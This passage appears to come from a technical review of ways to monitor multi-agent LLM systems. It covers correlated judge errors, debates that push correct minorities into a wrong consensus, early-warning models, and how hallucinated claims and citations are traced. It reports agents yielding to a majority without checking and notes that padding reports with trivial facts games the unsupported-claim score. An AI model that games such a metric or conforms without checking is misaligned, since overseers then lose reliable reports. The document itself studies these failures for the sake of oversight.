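An operator with more than two models can hold an output unless all of them agree. Kohli (2026) tested nine models, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, from seven families in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*. For each of 1,000 pairs of sentences, the models judged whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The most common choice among 100 human annotators counted as correct.

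Kohli computed the effective number of votes for k judges as k / (1 + (k − 1)φ), the formula that Fortuna and Bertalanič applied to copies of one model. The average error correlation between pairs of judges, φ, was 0.391, so nine judges were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent votes. With the same φ, five judges would be worth 1.95 votes, and no number of judges could be worth more than 1/0.391, or 2.56.

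The majority vote was right on 72.0% of the items and the best single judge on 71.8%. On two similar datasets, the panel did worse than its best judge by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. Weighting the judges by estimated accuracy barely helped. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised φ to 0.456, which made their votes equivalent to only 1.94 independent votes.

All nine judges agreed on 319 of the 1,000 items and were wrong on 9.1% of those. If their errors had been independent, they would have been wrong on about 0.02%. Withholding items when the judges disagreed still worked much better than withholding them at random. The majority was wrong on 28% of all items, so accepting only the unanimous ones cut the error rate by two thirds. The 681 items withheld included about 250 of the 280 errors.

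Some of these errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences, since Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree. But ambiguity does not fully explain them, because the nine judges were still worth only 2.67 votes on the 179 items where at least 80% of the annotators agreed.

Unanimous verdicts can be mostly right even when the number of effective votes is low. *SynthAVE* (Scarinci, Negri and colleagues, 2026) used 21 judges at Amazon, seven models with three prompts each, to check whether product descriptions supported statements about attributes such as colour and material. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.36, so the panel was worth only 21 / (1 + 20 × 0.36) = 2.6 votes. A human expert audited 100 of the unanimous verdicts and found no errors, though with a sample of that size the true error rate could still be about 3%. The task was also easier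 than Kohli's, and the audit covered only cases in which the panel agreed with an existing label. The number of effective votes measures how redundant the judges are, so an operator has to measure their accuracy separately.

### Questions that every model gets wrong

Pairwise correlation also cannot determine how often a whole group fails together, however much data is available. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proves this with three models, here called X, Y and Z. Each of the two cases below has four equally common types of question.

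| Type of question | Wrong in the first case | Wrong in the second case |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | nobody | X, Y and Z |
| 2 | X and Y | X |
| 3 | X and Z | Y |
| 4 | Y and Z | Z |

Suppose each of three models is wrong on half the questions and each pair is wrong together on a quarter of them, so every pairwise correlation between their errors is zero. All three could still fail together on a quarter of the questions, or on none.

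Chen then measured the all-models-wrong rate for 67 models from 21 providers. All 67 failed on 17 of 330 competition mathematics problems from MATH-500, or 5.2% (95% confidence interval 3.0% to 8.1%). A vote, or any other method that selects one of the models' answers, can therefore be right on at most 94.8% of these problems. A statistical model fitted to the correlations of all the pairs predicted an all-models-wrong rate of only 2.3%. A simpler version fitted pairs exactly, but its underestimate grew with the size of the group, as it would if every model failed a few problems for a common reason.

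Seventeen problems is a small sample, and a mistake in the answer key or the grading program would also make every model look wrong. Chen guarded against such mistakes in a set of 63 hard programming problems by including only those for which the grader passed a known correct solution. All 18 models tested on this set failed the same five problems, or 7.9%. The results are weaker evidence about today's best systems, because Chen left out models sold specifically as reasoning models, and the best single model solved only 83.6% of the MATH-500 problems.

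The rate at which all models are wrong is an upper limit on the rate of errors that a disagreement monitor misses, because models that are all wrong may still give different answers, which the monitor would flag. In Kohli's test, all nine judges were wrong on 51 items but gave the same wrong answer on only 29. A yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, so models that all get it wrong must agree, and the monitor misses the error. *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) describes a test in which four models answered 3,000 yes-or-no questions about features of the world's writing systems. All four gave the same wrong answer on 172 of them (5.7%).

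Multiple-choice tests can hide questions that no model can answer, because in a large group some model usually guesses right. Chen found that at least one of 52 models correctly answered each of 130 multiple-choice questions from GPQA. When 18 models had to answer in their own words, all of them failed on 10 of 79 questions, or 12.7%. Joint failure is also more likely in a smaller group, and the rate depended on the grading. Five language models judged the answers, and the rate was 3.8% when approval from any one judge was enough. Agents write free text most of the time, so multiple-choice results may still make a group look safer than it is.

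### Whether to mix models

The case for mixed teams is clearest when the alternative is several copies of one model. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) reports that on a hard selection of MMLU questions, the error correlation was 0.886 in teams of copies and 0.735 in mixed teams. The effective number of agents was slightly higher in mixed teams, at 1.34 compared with 1.12.

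Using different models from the same company can also reduce shared errors. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) reports tests with Hanabi, a card game in which players must infer what their teammates know. Observers running on four different Claude models all misread a teammate at once in 7.5% of cases, compared with 9.0% for copies of Claude Opus, although the copies were individually more accurate.

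Mixing different models also tends to help more than varying the prompt. In a study by Scarinci and colleagues, three judges from different model families got 91.8% of the labels right, compared with 89.9% for three judges from one family given different prompts. Their full panel beat each individual judge, unlike Kohli's.

The members of a voting group need to be about equally good, because two weaker models that agree can outvote a stronger one that is right. Chen compared three models of similar accuracy with three samples from the best single model on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. The error correlation was 0.42 for the mixed group and 0.80 for the single model's samples, and the mixed group's majority vote was right 2.7 percentage points more often on average. On MATH-500, the gain was 2.0 points and could have been due to chance. When Chen formed all 455 possible trios from 15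 models of unequal quality, the majority vote on the hard questions was on average 10 points less accurate than the best member of the trio.

Models also share errors when they estimate quantities. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, asked 15 open models 529 questions whose answers can only be estimated. Combining five models of similar accuracy reduced the error by 6.6% compared with teams of copies of those models. But none of 4,928 mixed teams was significantly better than a team of copies of its most accurate member. All 15 models overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones, and averaging cannot cancel errors in the same direction. After Fortuna and Bertalanič corrected for this tendency, the errors of different models still had a correlation of 0.60 to 0.69. Models from the same family did not have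 measurably more similar errors than other models, and suspected mistakes in the answer key explained little of the overlap.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found even more overlap among forecasts from GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. Their errors on 568 questions had an average correlation of 0.77, so by Kohli's formula the three models were worth about 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.77) = 1.2 independent votes. Some of this correlation is unavoidable, because an unexpected event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction. The paper gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, but that range comes from other research, so the comparison is approximate.

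Most of the evidence against mixing models concerns accuracy, which matters if the operator wants to replace the best model's answer with a vote. A second model used as an alarm only has to flag claims that may be false. Suppose the writer in the bus example runs on the model that accepts 5% of false claims, and the operator adds the weaker model that accepts 10%. A vote with the weaker model would probably not improve the report, but if the two models' errors have a correlation of 0.3, the weaker model would still reject about half of the false claims that the stronger one accepts. It would also reject some true claims, which the formula for false agreement doesn't count.

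Model family is therefore a reasonable basis for listing candidates, but a poor one for choosing among them. It is better to test the candidates on labelled examples of the actual work and measure both their accuracy and their shared errors. *Which Models Work Well Together?* (2026) describes such a method for picking three models out of 11. Averaged over seven benchmarks, teams chosen for accuracy and few shared errors answered 75.5% of questions correctly, compared with 74.7% for teams chosen for accuracy alone and 71.9% for random teams. Most of the gain over random teams came from choosing accurate models, and also selecting for few shared errors added 0.8 points.

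Measuring shared errors takes far more labels than measuring accuracy. If 10% of all claims are false and two models both accept 2.5% of the false claims, a sample of 1,000 labelled claims will contain about two or three shared errors. Finding 25 would take about 10,000 labelled claims, and that is enough only for a rough estimate.

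## Agents that debate: what disagreement shows once they have talked

The models in the last section were wrong together without communicating. In many multi-agent systems, however, agents answer the same question, read each other's answers and then revise their own, so whether a monitor finds disagreement depends on when it compares their answers.

### 7,300 debates

Pitre, Hou and colleagues at Virginia Tech ran 7,300 debates on eight datasets for *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026). The tasks included calculations from financial reports, medical questions, ethical judgments, programming, and questions that require combining facts from several documents. Most teams had three, five or seven agents, running on open-weight models with 3 to 120 billion parameters. Some teams could search documents or use a calculator, and some had assigned roles or a supervisor.

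Most debates outside the programming tasks followed the same procedure. In round one, each agent answered alone and stated its confidence from 0 to 100. In later rounds, it read the others' previous answers, confidence and explanations, and kept or changed its own answer. The debate ended when all the answers were equivalent. If they still differed after five rounds, the debate ended and a moderator model chose one.

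Of the 7,300 debates, 3,543 ended with a wrong answer, 3,211 of them after more than one round. Pitre and colleagues had a language model summarise what went wrong in each of these 3,211 debates, and built a list of error types from the summaries. One of the most common was premature consensus, in which agents converge too early or follow the majority without checking the answer themselves.

Three people annotated each of 200 failed debates. They first described the errors in their own words, and 93.4% of these errors fitted one of the detailed labels. They then chose labels from the list, and the overlap between annotators (labels in common divided by all labels used) was 0.73. The automatic labels had an F1 score of 0.84 (a combination of precision and recall) against the final human labels, so they match human judgment fairly well, at least when everyone knows that the debate failed.

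On the six non-programming datasets, premature consensus occurred in 71% of failed debates and 20% of a sample of 500 successful ones. This comparison probably exaggerates the difference, because the model that labelled the failures was told that the debates had failed and asked to explain why, while the model that labelled the successes was not told the outcome. The failed debates may also have been about harder questions.

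A smaller set of 304 debates avoids both problems. The debates are paired by question, with one in each pair ending in a right answer and the other in a wrong one, and the labelling model was not told which was which. The model labelled 134 of the debates as having premature consensus, and these were split almost evenly between right and wrong answers. Although agreeing without checking is bad practice, in this set it was hardly a sign that the answer was wrong.

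### Why agreement loses value

Suppose three agents each answer 70% of yes-or-no questions correctly, and their errors are independent. Before they talk, all three agree on 37% of the questions, and 93% of those unanimous answers are right. If the odd one out always joins the other two during discussion, they end up agreeing on every question, and 78% of their answers are right. The team is then as accurate as a majority vote without discussion, but its agreement no longer helps anyone tell right answers from wrong ones.

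Real debates can come close to this. *Who Convinced Whom?* (Batra, Thukral and colleagues, 2026) compared three copies of a small model that debated with three copies that reconsidered their answers equally often without seeing anyone else's. The experiment was repeated with three different models. Among groups that disagreed at first, 94% to 99% of those that debated were unanimous after twelve rounds, compared with about 36% of those that reconsidered alone.

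By the last section's formula for effective votes, three debating agents were worth only 1.02 to 1.07 independent votes after twelve rounds, while three agents that reconsidered alone were worth 1.70 to 2.10. Debate therefore raised the correlation between the agents' successes from 0.21–0.38 to at least 0.90. In a larger test with three rounds, debate was about one percentage point more accurate than a vote on the first answers for two of the three models and showed no clear gain for the third. Debating agents were also unanimously wrong more often than agents that reconsidered alone, by 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points.

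Most disagreement can disappear in a single round of debate. Shu (2026), in *Unanimity Without Persuasion*, asked seven models from seven companies whether programs were correct. Among the 291 programs on which every model gave a readable verdict in every round, the share with unanimous verdicts rose from 39.5% to 95.2% after the models saw each other's verdicts once. The majority's accuracy barely changed, from 91.8% to 92.4%. Before the debate, 16 of the 24 wrong majorities had at least one dissenter. After three rounds, all 22 wrong majorities were unanimous.

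Shu concludes that disagreement had flagged two thirds of the errors, but that is only slightly better than chance. The judges disagreed on about 60% of these programs, so flagging the same number at random would have caught 14 or 15 errors instead of 16. Narrow splits were more useful. Across all 600 programs, the majority was wrong on 34.7% of the 4–3 votes and 14.5% of the rest. Most of the programs with 4–3 votes dropped out of the later rounds because at least one judge, usually the same one, gave an unreadable reply.

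The judges converged even without seeing each other's arguments. When Shu asked them to take a second look without showing them the other verdicts, unanimity rose 80% as much as it did in the debate. When they saw the real verdicts without any reasoning, it rose 91.5% as much. In another test, Shu showed the judges random verdicts, and 89.5% of their changes were towards the random majority. Apparently, a second look makes models willing to change their verdicts, and the majority they are shown largely determines the direction of the change.

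### One debate, round by round

Suppose the operator of the bus system gives the cold-weather question to three agents. All three read the transit agency's table, which shows that range falls 32% on days below −5 °C. The figures in brackets are the agents' stated confidence.

| Round | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32%, only below −5 °C (80) | 32% all winter (80) | 32% all winter (75) |
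| 2 | 32%, only below −5 °C (65) | 32% all winter (90) | 32% all winter (85) |
| 3 | 32% all winter (90) | 32% all winter (95) | 32% all winter (90) |

In round one, A is right but outnumbered. In round two, B and C each see that another agent gave the same answer and treat this as confirmation, without rechecking the table. A keeps its answer, but with less confidence. In round three, A writes that the other agents interpret the table consistently, and switches. All three now agree, so the debate stops. A monitor that reads only the last round finds no disagreement and an average confidence of 92. Storing the first round would preserve a record of the 2–1 split and the condition that got lost.

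One of Shu's judges behaved much like agent A. It correctly found a bug, then withdrew its objection, citing the vote count rather than the code: "The majority of reviewers correctly identified this as a correct implementation."

An agent's explanation for changing its answer may also reveal little about the real cause of the change. Batra and colleagues made agents answer immediately after reading the others' messages, before writing any reasoning. Among agents that went on to change their answer, 49% to 65% already gave the new answer at this point. The figure for agents that reconsidered alone was 13% to 35%.

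Some agents that give in also retain traces of the reasoning behind their first answer. In *Silent Dissent*, Ni and Zou (2026) asked models for facts such as the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia stands, then had three scripted agents insist on a wrong answer such as Rome. Ni and Zou searched the activations of models that gave in for the unspoken intermediate step, "Spain". This step was more detectable than an unrelated country by 22 to 85 percentage points in three of four models, and by 3 points in the fourth. A unanimous team can therefore contain models whose activations still point to a different answer. This doesn't show that those models privately believed their first answer, since a model may compute the step whenever it reads the question.

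### How often a correct minority loses

In 13.5% of the debates that Pitre and colleagues analysed on the six non-programming datasets, a minority had the right answer in round one but the team's final answer was wrong. In another 5.8%, a correct minority's answer became the final one. Correct minorities therefore lost about 70% of the time. They did worst on ethical judgments, where they lost in 28.8% of debates and won in 1.9%. They did best on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several documents, losing in 12.3% of debates and winning in 9.9%.

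Correct minorities prevailed less often in larger teams. They prevailed about 41% of the time with three agents (winning in 7.9% of all debates and losing in 11.4%), but only about 12% of the time with seven (2.5% and 17.7%). A minority in a team of three is one agent against two, while in a team of seven it may be one against six.

A split between agents is a reason to check the answer against a source or a calculation, not to side with the dissenter. He, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *Minority Sentinel*, ran debates between models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on 1,754 questions. After two rounds of discussion, 686 debates were still split 2–1, and the minority was right in 25.5% of those. Always following the minority would have lowered accuracy by 19 percentage points.

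He and colleagues also found that 39% of their debates were still split at the end, so discussion does not always produce agreement. They had told one agent to resist conformity, which may have contributed to these splits. In one set-up in *The Consistency Illusion* (2026), a round of debate even raised the share of questions with no majority answer from 0.4% to 15.2%.

### Confidence during the discussion

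Agents tend to become more confident as they talk, whether or not they are right. The table gives the average stated confidence that Pitre and colleagues found. The first-round figures are the final values minus the rise.

| | Debates that ended right | Debates that ended wrong |
|---|---|---|
| First round | 87.6 | 78.9 |
| Final round | 93.1 | 89.3 |
| Rise from first to final round | 5.5 | 10.5 |
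| Rise after an agent changed its answer | 10.6 | 7.4 |

Confidence rose almost twice as much in debates that ended wrong as in those that ended right. This shrank the confidence gap between them from 8.7 points to 3.8, so a threshold would probably work better on first-round confidence. However, Pitre and colleagues do not report an AUROC for either round, and averages alone cannot show whether it would. In *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026), the AUROC of confidence rose slightly, from 0.535 in round one to 0.606 in round two, but both values are poor. Second-round confidence correlated at 0.69 with first-round confidence and only 0.10 with correctness.

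Models can become more confident during a debate even when the two sides cannot both be justified in their confidence. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025), models argued opposite sides of a question and estimated their own chance of winning. The average estimate rose from 73% to 83% over the debate, although the two sides' chances should add up to 100%. When models debated copies of themselves and were told in the prompt that their chance of winning was 50%, the average still rose to 57%. *CRAwDAD* (2025) reports a related pattern between two reasoning models. A model was more likely to change its answer when its opponent was more confident, and it often became more confident in the new answer than it had been in the old one.

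Pitre and colleagues recommend against using stated confidence alone to decide which agent to trust or when to stop, but it may still be useful. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) proves that, in a simplified model of debate, weighting answers by confidence improves the agents' beliefs on average if more confident answers are more often right. In Pitre and colleagues' data, this condition seems to hold only weakly by the end of a debate.

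The other result comes from Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026). In *From Debate to Decision*, they had each agent state a probability for every option of a multiple-choice question. A program averages these probabilities across agents and keeps every option whose average is above a threshold. It sets the threshold on labelled questions so that it keeps the right option at least 95% of the time. If it keeps exactly one option, the system acts on it; otherwise a person decides. For example, if the threshold is 0.15 and the two leading options average 0.70 and 0.20, the program keeps both and the question goes to a person, even if all the agents chose the same option.

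In these debates, the agents ended up unanimously agreeing on a wrong answer to 23.9% of the questions on which they had initially disagreed. The program flagged 81.9% of all wrong consensuses in the final round, but did so by sending many more questions to people, and simple thresholds on the top probability did about as well. The full set of probabilities evidently retains some of the uncertainty that is lost when each agent reports only its top answer.

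### Predicting a bad turn one round ahead

Pitre and colleagues also built an early-warning model that predicts errors in the discussion before they start. They trained and tested it on the 304 paired debates. After each round, a program computes 40 numbers from the agents' answers and stated confidence, without reading their messages. These numbers describe

- how the answers are split, including the majority's share and whether there is a lone dissenter;
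- which agents changed their answers, and whether they moved towards the majority;
- oscillation, such as an agent returning to an answer it had abandoned;
- the average confidence, its spread, and the gap between majority and minority.

A random forest, which combines the predictions of 300 decision trees, then estimates the chance that a particular error will begin in the next round. In the bus debate, the warning would have to come after round two, when the answers are still split 2–1 but the confidence gap between majority and minority has risen from −2.5 to 22.5 points.

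The model predicts three errors: premature consensus, failed recovery after disagreement, and failed recovery after an unknown answer. In the second, the agents never settle a visible disagreement on its merits. In the third, an agent gives no answer and later either abstains again or copies another agent's answer without engaging with the evidence. The table compares the model with a rule that warns whenever the answers differ, and with GPT-4.1-mini reading the messages so far. Each cell lists precision, recall and AUROC.

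| Error (share of debates) | Early-warning model | Warning on every split | Language-model judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premature consensus (44%) | 0.60 / 0.69 / 0.75 | 0.45 / 0.97 / 0.56 | 0.46 / 0.46 / 0.57 |
| Failed recovery after disagreement (45%) | 0.52 / 0.70 / 0.78 | 0.46 / 0.96 / 0.57 | 0.46 / 0.33 / 0.58 |
| Failed recovery after an unknown answer (31%) | 0.88 / 0.74 / 0.96 | 0.32 / 0.98 / 0.56 | 0.72 / 0.63 / 0.79 |

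For premature consensus, the split rule caught about 130 of the 134 cases but raised around 159 false alarms in the other 170 debates. Its precision of 0.45 is almost the same as the base rate, so it was little better than warning in every debate. The early-warning model caught about 92 cases with around 62 false alarms. Which is better depends on how much work a warning triggers. If it triggers only a quick lookup, an operator may prefer the split rule, which misses about four cases instead of 42.

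The language-model judge performed close to chance on the first two errors, although it could read the whole discussion. Its yes-or-no answers produce many ties, which limits its AUROC, but its precision and recall were also lower than the early-warning model's.

Much simpler methods came fairly close to the early-warning model. One regression used only the round number, whether the answers were split and how many different answers there were, and its AUROCs were 0.70, 0.72 and 0.78. A rule that warned whenever an agent abstained predicted failed recovery after an unknown answer with a precision of 0.74 and a recall of 0.92, which is arguably better than the model's result.

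The larger problem is that all three errors the model predicts were about as common in debates that ended with the right answer as in those that ended with a wrong one. Even a perfect early-warning model would therefore interrupt good debates about as often as bad ones. Pitre and colleagues also did not test whether acting on a warning improves the final answer. The labels are somewhat noisy, since two labelling runs agreed about premature consensus in only 81% of debates.

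He and colleagues trained a classifier to predict a more useful target, whether the minority in a 2–1 split is right. It uses 22 features of the debate, such as how often agents endorsed each side's reasoning and whether the minority introduced new arguments. Eight of these come from GPT-4o's ratings of the reasoning. The classifier overturned 48 majority votes, 39 of them correctly (81%), which raised overall accuracy by 1.7 percentage points. When GPT-4o read the debates and decided by itself, it overturned 164 votes, only 70 correctly (43%), and accuracy fell by 1.4 points.

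The classifier's reported gain is probably slightly overstated, because He and colleagues chose a threshold for each dataset using the same predictions they scored. With a single threshold for all datasets, the gain was at most 1.1 points. But in both studies, a small statistical model of how the debate went did better than a language model asked to judge the debate.

### When discussion corrects errors

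Discussion can also repair mistakes. In *Preventing Error Propagation in Multi-Agent AI through Runtime Monitoring*, Sakib and Das (2026) had two older models, Phi-3 and Gemma-2, answer multiple-choice questions separately, then let each revise its answers after seeing the other's reasoning. On 58 cybersecurity questions, Phi-3's accuracy rose from 60% to 93%. It corrected 20 wrong answers and changed one right answer to a wrong one.

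Gemma-2 had already answered 88% of these questions correctly, so Phi-3 could have made most of this gain by copying its answers. However, both models ended at 93%, three questions above Gemma-2's starting score, so the exchange probably added something. On 98 networking questions, Gemma-2 corrected five answers after the exchange but changed six correct answers to wrong ones. Sakib and Das had no control in which a model reconsidered alone. They also propose using how much two agents' reasoning differs as a warning sign, but their results cover accuracy, not how well this measure detects errors.

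The debates at Virginia Tech also contain many corrections. Across the six datasets, 20.7% of debates went from a wrong majority in round one to a right final answer, and only 3.6% went the other way. The highest recovery rate, 56%, was on medical questions, but agents failed to give an answer at some point in half of those debates, so some recoveries probably supplied a missing answer rather than correcting a wrong one. On ethical judgments, debates went from right to wrong more often than from wrong to right (12.3% against 3.3%).

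Other results are also mixed. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (Wynn, Satija and Hadfield, 2025) compared debate with a vote on the initial answers for ten teams of older models. Debate lowered accuracy for all ten teams on common-sense questions and for seven on MMLU, but raised it for six on GSM8K's arithmetic problems. In a pilot test in *When Order Matters* (2026), accuracy and unanimity on 50 difficult science questions both rose over the first four rounds. An operator may therefore have good reason to let agents talk.

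### Recording answers before the discussion

An operator can keep the benefits of discussion and still measure the agents' initial disagreement by storing each agent's answer before it reads the others'. In debates like those at Virginia Tech, this takes almost no extra work because the agents already answer separately in the first round.

In Pitre and colleagues' results, answers were right 82% of the time when all the agents agreed in round one and 46% of the time when they needed more rounds. A system that accepted only answers that were unanimous in round one would accept about 27% of them, and 18% of those would be wrong, compared with 44% if it withheld answers at random. It would withhold 89% of the errors, but nearly half of the withheld answers would be right, so first-round agreement is more useful for deciding which answers to check than which to discard.

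Shu tested the timing directly by adding an outside check that ran each program on a fifth of its test cases. When allowed to overrule the judges only on 4–3 votes, the check corrected two of the 291 verdicts before the debate and introduced no errors. Only two 4–3 votes remained after one round of debate and none after two, and the check changed no verdict at either point. The gain before the debate was very small, but most of the contested programs were missing from this sample. Shu recommends running such checks before the judges take a second look, since a second look removed most of the disagreement even without discussion.

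Several other recommendations go beyond what these studies tested. Pitre and colleagues advise operators to preserve dissenting answers, verify the minority's evidence before a decision, and use supervisors that question unsupported claims. They did not compare debates with and without a rule that protects dissent, but they did test teams with and without a supervisor. Supervisors reduced oscillation but not the overall failure rate. Giving agents access to documents had a much larger effect, cutting the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4% on questions that combine several facts.

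The stored answer should also stay visible to the agent that gave it. When Ni and Zou replaced a small Qwen model's earlier answer with a note that it had submitted one, the model gave in to the scripted majority in 89% of cases, up from 8%.

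## Unsupported statements in research reports written by several agents

Agents that agree may all be repeating a claim that appears in none of their sources. The unsupported-claim share can reveal this because it compares the output with documents instead of other models' answers. It suits research reports, which come with citations and are usually too long for anyone to check in full.

### From a report to a percentage

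Suppose the bus report contains this passage: "The transit agency has run 40 electric buses since 2023. They lose 32% of their range on days below −5 °C." A program that computes the share works in five steps:

1. Split the text into statements. Here they might be the number of buses, the starting year and the loss of range.
2. Restore missing context. Nobody can check "They lose 32% of their range" on its own, so the program replaces "They" with "The transit agency's electric buses".
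3. Find the source passage, either on the cited page or among everything the agents retrieved.
4. Have a model judge whether the passage supports the statement.
5. Divide the number of unsupported statements by the total.

The result can change at any of these steps even if the report does not. *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (2024) points out that splitting a text into claims can lose a claim or introduce one that the text does not contain. Restoring context mostly prevents false alarms. In *DnDScore* (2024), it changed a verdict from supported to unsupported only 3.3% of the time. More typically, it made a true statement easier to verify, often by replacing a pronoun with a name.

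The share of unsupported statements can depend even more on the choice of denominator. Suppose that, of the 20 statements in a report, 12 cite pages that support them, 3 cite pages that do not, 2 cite pages that fail to load, and 3 have no citation. The share is 3 out of 15, or 20%, if the program counts only the statements it can check. It is 5 out of 17, or 29%, if the program counts every cited statement, and 8 out of 20, or 40%, if it counts all statements. Published figures differ in this way. The evaluation in *Thomson* (2026), a report on training a language model, leaves out cited sources that the program cannot retrieve, whereas Hirsch and colleagues count a sentence without a citation as an error if it needs one.

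An agent can also lower its share of unsupported statements without becoming more accurate, by adding obvious facts. *Core* (2024) describes a biography of Joe Biden that repeats "Biden is a human" ten times and gets a perfect score. If 3 of a report's 20 statements are unsupported, adding 20 obvious facts halves the share from 15% to 7.5%. *Core* proposes counting only informative statements, and each only once.

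Deleting doubtful claims also reduces unsupported content. In *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat (2026) took 916 answers that a detector had flagged and deleted every claim that a second checker rated as probably unsupported. According to one judge model, the share of answers with unsupported content fell from 91% to 65%, but only 64% of the text was left. Rewriting the claims instead kept 80% of the text, and 71% of the answers still had unsupported content. Deletion also removed a lot of sound material. Among the claims marked for deletion that the researchers could match to human annotations, 60% contained no annotated error.

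### Which agent introduced the error

The share for a finished report does not show where the errors came from. Hirsch and colleagues traced them through three open-source research systems, Nvidia's AI-Q, MS-Agent and TrajectoryKit, on 20 assignments from the DeepResearch Bench benchmark. In all three, searchers condense web pages, researchers write notes with citations, and an orchestrator, like the writer in the bus example, produces the final report. AI-Q also has a planner, and MS-Agent has a reporter that drafts the chapters.

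Their method compares each sentence with the material that the agent received, not with the original web pages. It uses GPT-5 mini as the judge and has three stages:

1. The judge copies out every passage in the agent's inputs that supports the sentence. If these passages do not fully support it, the sentence is a hallucination.
2. The program removes the passages that came without a citation. If the rest no longer support the sentence, the agent relied on uncited input.
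3. The program compares the sentence's citations with those of the passages behind it. The agent may have dropped all of them or only some.

To trace an error, the program starts with a sentence in the final report that its cited pages do not support, and tests the agent that wrote it. If that agent passes, the program tests the agent that supplied the supporting passages. It continues back in this way until it finds a mistake or reaches a web page.

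In the bus example, the writer's claim that the buses lose a third of their range "every winter" matches the researcher's note, "range falls 32% in winter", so the writer passes. The note does not match the transit agency's table, which gives the figure only for days below −5 °C, so the program attributes the error to the researcher. An operator who compares the report only with the notes will miss that the original source does not support the claim. Hirsch and colleagues found real cases of errors passed between agents in this way, including one in which a searcher fabricated a claim and both the researcher and the orchestrator repeated it accurately.

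Comparing a report with the agents' notes can also flag details that the source supports. AI-Q's orchestrator added details about a study of Japanese consumers that appeared in none of its notes, yet some of them were on the cited page, possibly because the model's training data covered the subject.

The table shows how often each agent made a mistake in a sample of 110 to 200 of its sentences or extracts. The last two rows describe the final reports.

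| | AI-Q | MS-Agent | TrajectoryKit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | 22% | – | – |
| Searcher, extracts copied from a page | 4% | 6% | – |
| Searcher, summaries | 62% | 1% | 15% |
| Researcher | 71% | 47% | 50% |
| Reporter | – | 62% | – |
| Orchestrator | 31% | 17% | 93% |
| Sentences that their cited sources support | 59% | 29% | 7% |
| Errors traced to the orchestrator | 85% | 53% | 100% |

Agents that condensed one page at a time made few mistakes. AI-Q's search summaries did much worse, and each of them covers several pages.

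In AI-Q and MS-Agent, most of the researcher agents' mistakes were hallucinations (79% and 92%), while most of the orchestrators' mistakes concerned citations. Hirsch and colleagues think the choice of model explains this, but they did not test the explanation by swapping the models. Both systems use weaker models for the researchers than for the orchestrators, and TrajectoryKit, which uses one small model throughout, hallucinated at every stage.

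The share of unsupported sentences is a poor guide to which system fabricates more. It was 41% for AI-Q and 71% for MS-Agent, but hallucinations made up about 31% of the traced errors in AI-Q and only 11% in MS-Agent, whose reports sometimes cited internal notes instead of web pages. If these proportions apply to all the unsupported sentences, about 13% of AI-Q's sentences were hallucinations, compared with 8% of MS-Agent's. TrajectoryKit's high share did reflect fabrication, since hallucinations made up 95% of its errors. Its reports often cited a source for a precise statistic that the source does not contain.

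The program attributes so many errors to the orchestrators partly because of how it traces them. AI-Q's researchers made mistakes in 71% of their sentences but account for only 15% of the errors in the final reports. This is partly because not everything they write reaches the report, and partly because the program works backwards and stops at the first mistake it finds. If an orchestrator uses an uncited note, the program attributes the error to the orchestrator, even though the researcher left out the citation. A developer could just as well fix such an error by changing the researcher.

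The automatic labels are moderately accurate. Human annotators classified 50 sentences from AI-Q, and the program assigned the same label, out of six, to 76% of them. Because the sample is small, the true rate could be anywhere from about 63% to 86%. Corrected for chance, agreement was 0.62 on a scale where 1 is perfect, not far below the 0.71 between annotators. The program and the annotators also selected the same supporting passages for 75% of the relevant sentences.

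Nobody checked complete chains against human judgment. If each step is right about three times in four, a trace through two agents would be right only slightly more than half the time. The method is therefore better for finding an agent that often makes mistakes than for identifying which agent caused a particular mistake.

The results suggested two simple repairs for AI-Q. One gave the orchestrator the searchers' extracts instead of the researchers' error-prone notes, and the other added an instruction not to use information without a citation. On 50 assignments, each change raised the share of supported sentences from about 65% to 70% and left the quality score almost unchanged. The standard errors are three to four percentage points, so some of the gain may be due to chance.

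### Checking links and checking facts

Some citations give web addresses that don't load. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested the addresses that ten commercial models and agents had cited. When an address failed to load, they searched for it in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. If the archive had a copy, the page had existed and gone offline. If not, they counted the address as hallucinated.

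Depending on the system, 5% to 18% of the addresses failed to load, and 3% to 13% were hallucinated. Rao and colleagues describe their rates as lower bounds, but gaps in the archive can inflate the hallucination rate, because a real page that was never archived counts as hallucinated once it goes offline.

Two deep-research agents together hallucinated 10.7% of the web addresses they gave, compared with 4.8% for eight models with ordinary web search. This is weak evidence that deep research in general leads to more invented addresses, because Google's agent, based on Gemini 2.5 Pro, supplied almost three quarters of the two agents' addresses and hallucinated 13.3% of its own. OpenAI's agent hallucinated 3.5%, a lower rate than six of the eight search models.

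Dead links are fairly easy to fix. Rao and colleagues wrote a short program that tests whether a link works and whether the archive has a copy, and let three models use it on their own citations. The share of failing links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, and to below 1% for the other two. A smaller model, GPT-5 nano, kept proposing links that the program had already rejected. The program could not classify 10% to 20% of the links, sometimes because the site blocked automated visits.

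A working link may still fail to support the sentence that cites it. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, had 14 models write reports in response to 130 research queries. They tested whether each cited page loaded, whether it was on the right topic, and whether it supported the facts in the sentence. Four of the models illustrate the pattern:

| Model | Link works | Page is relevant | Page supports the facts |
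|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 99% | 96% | 77% |
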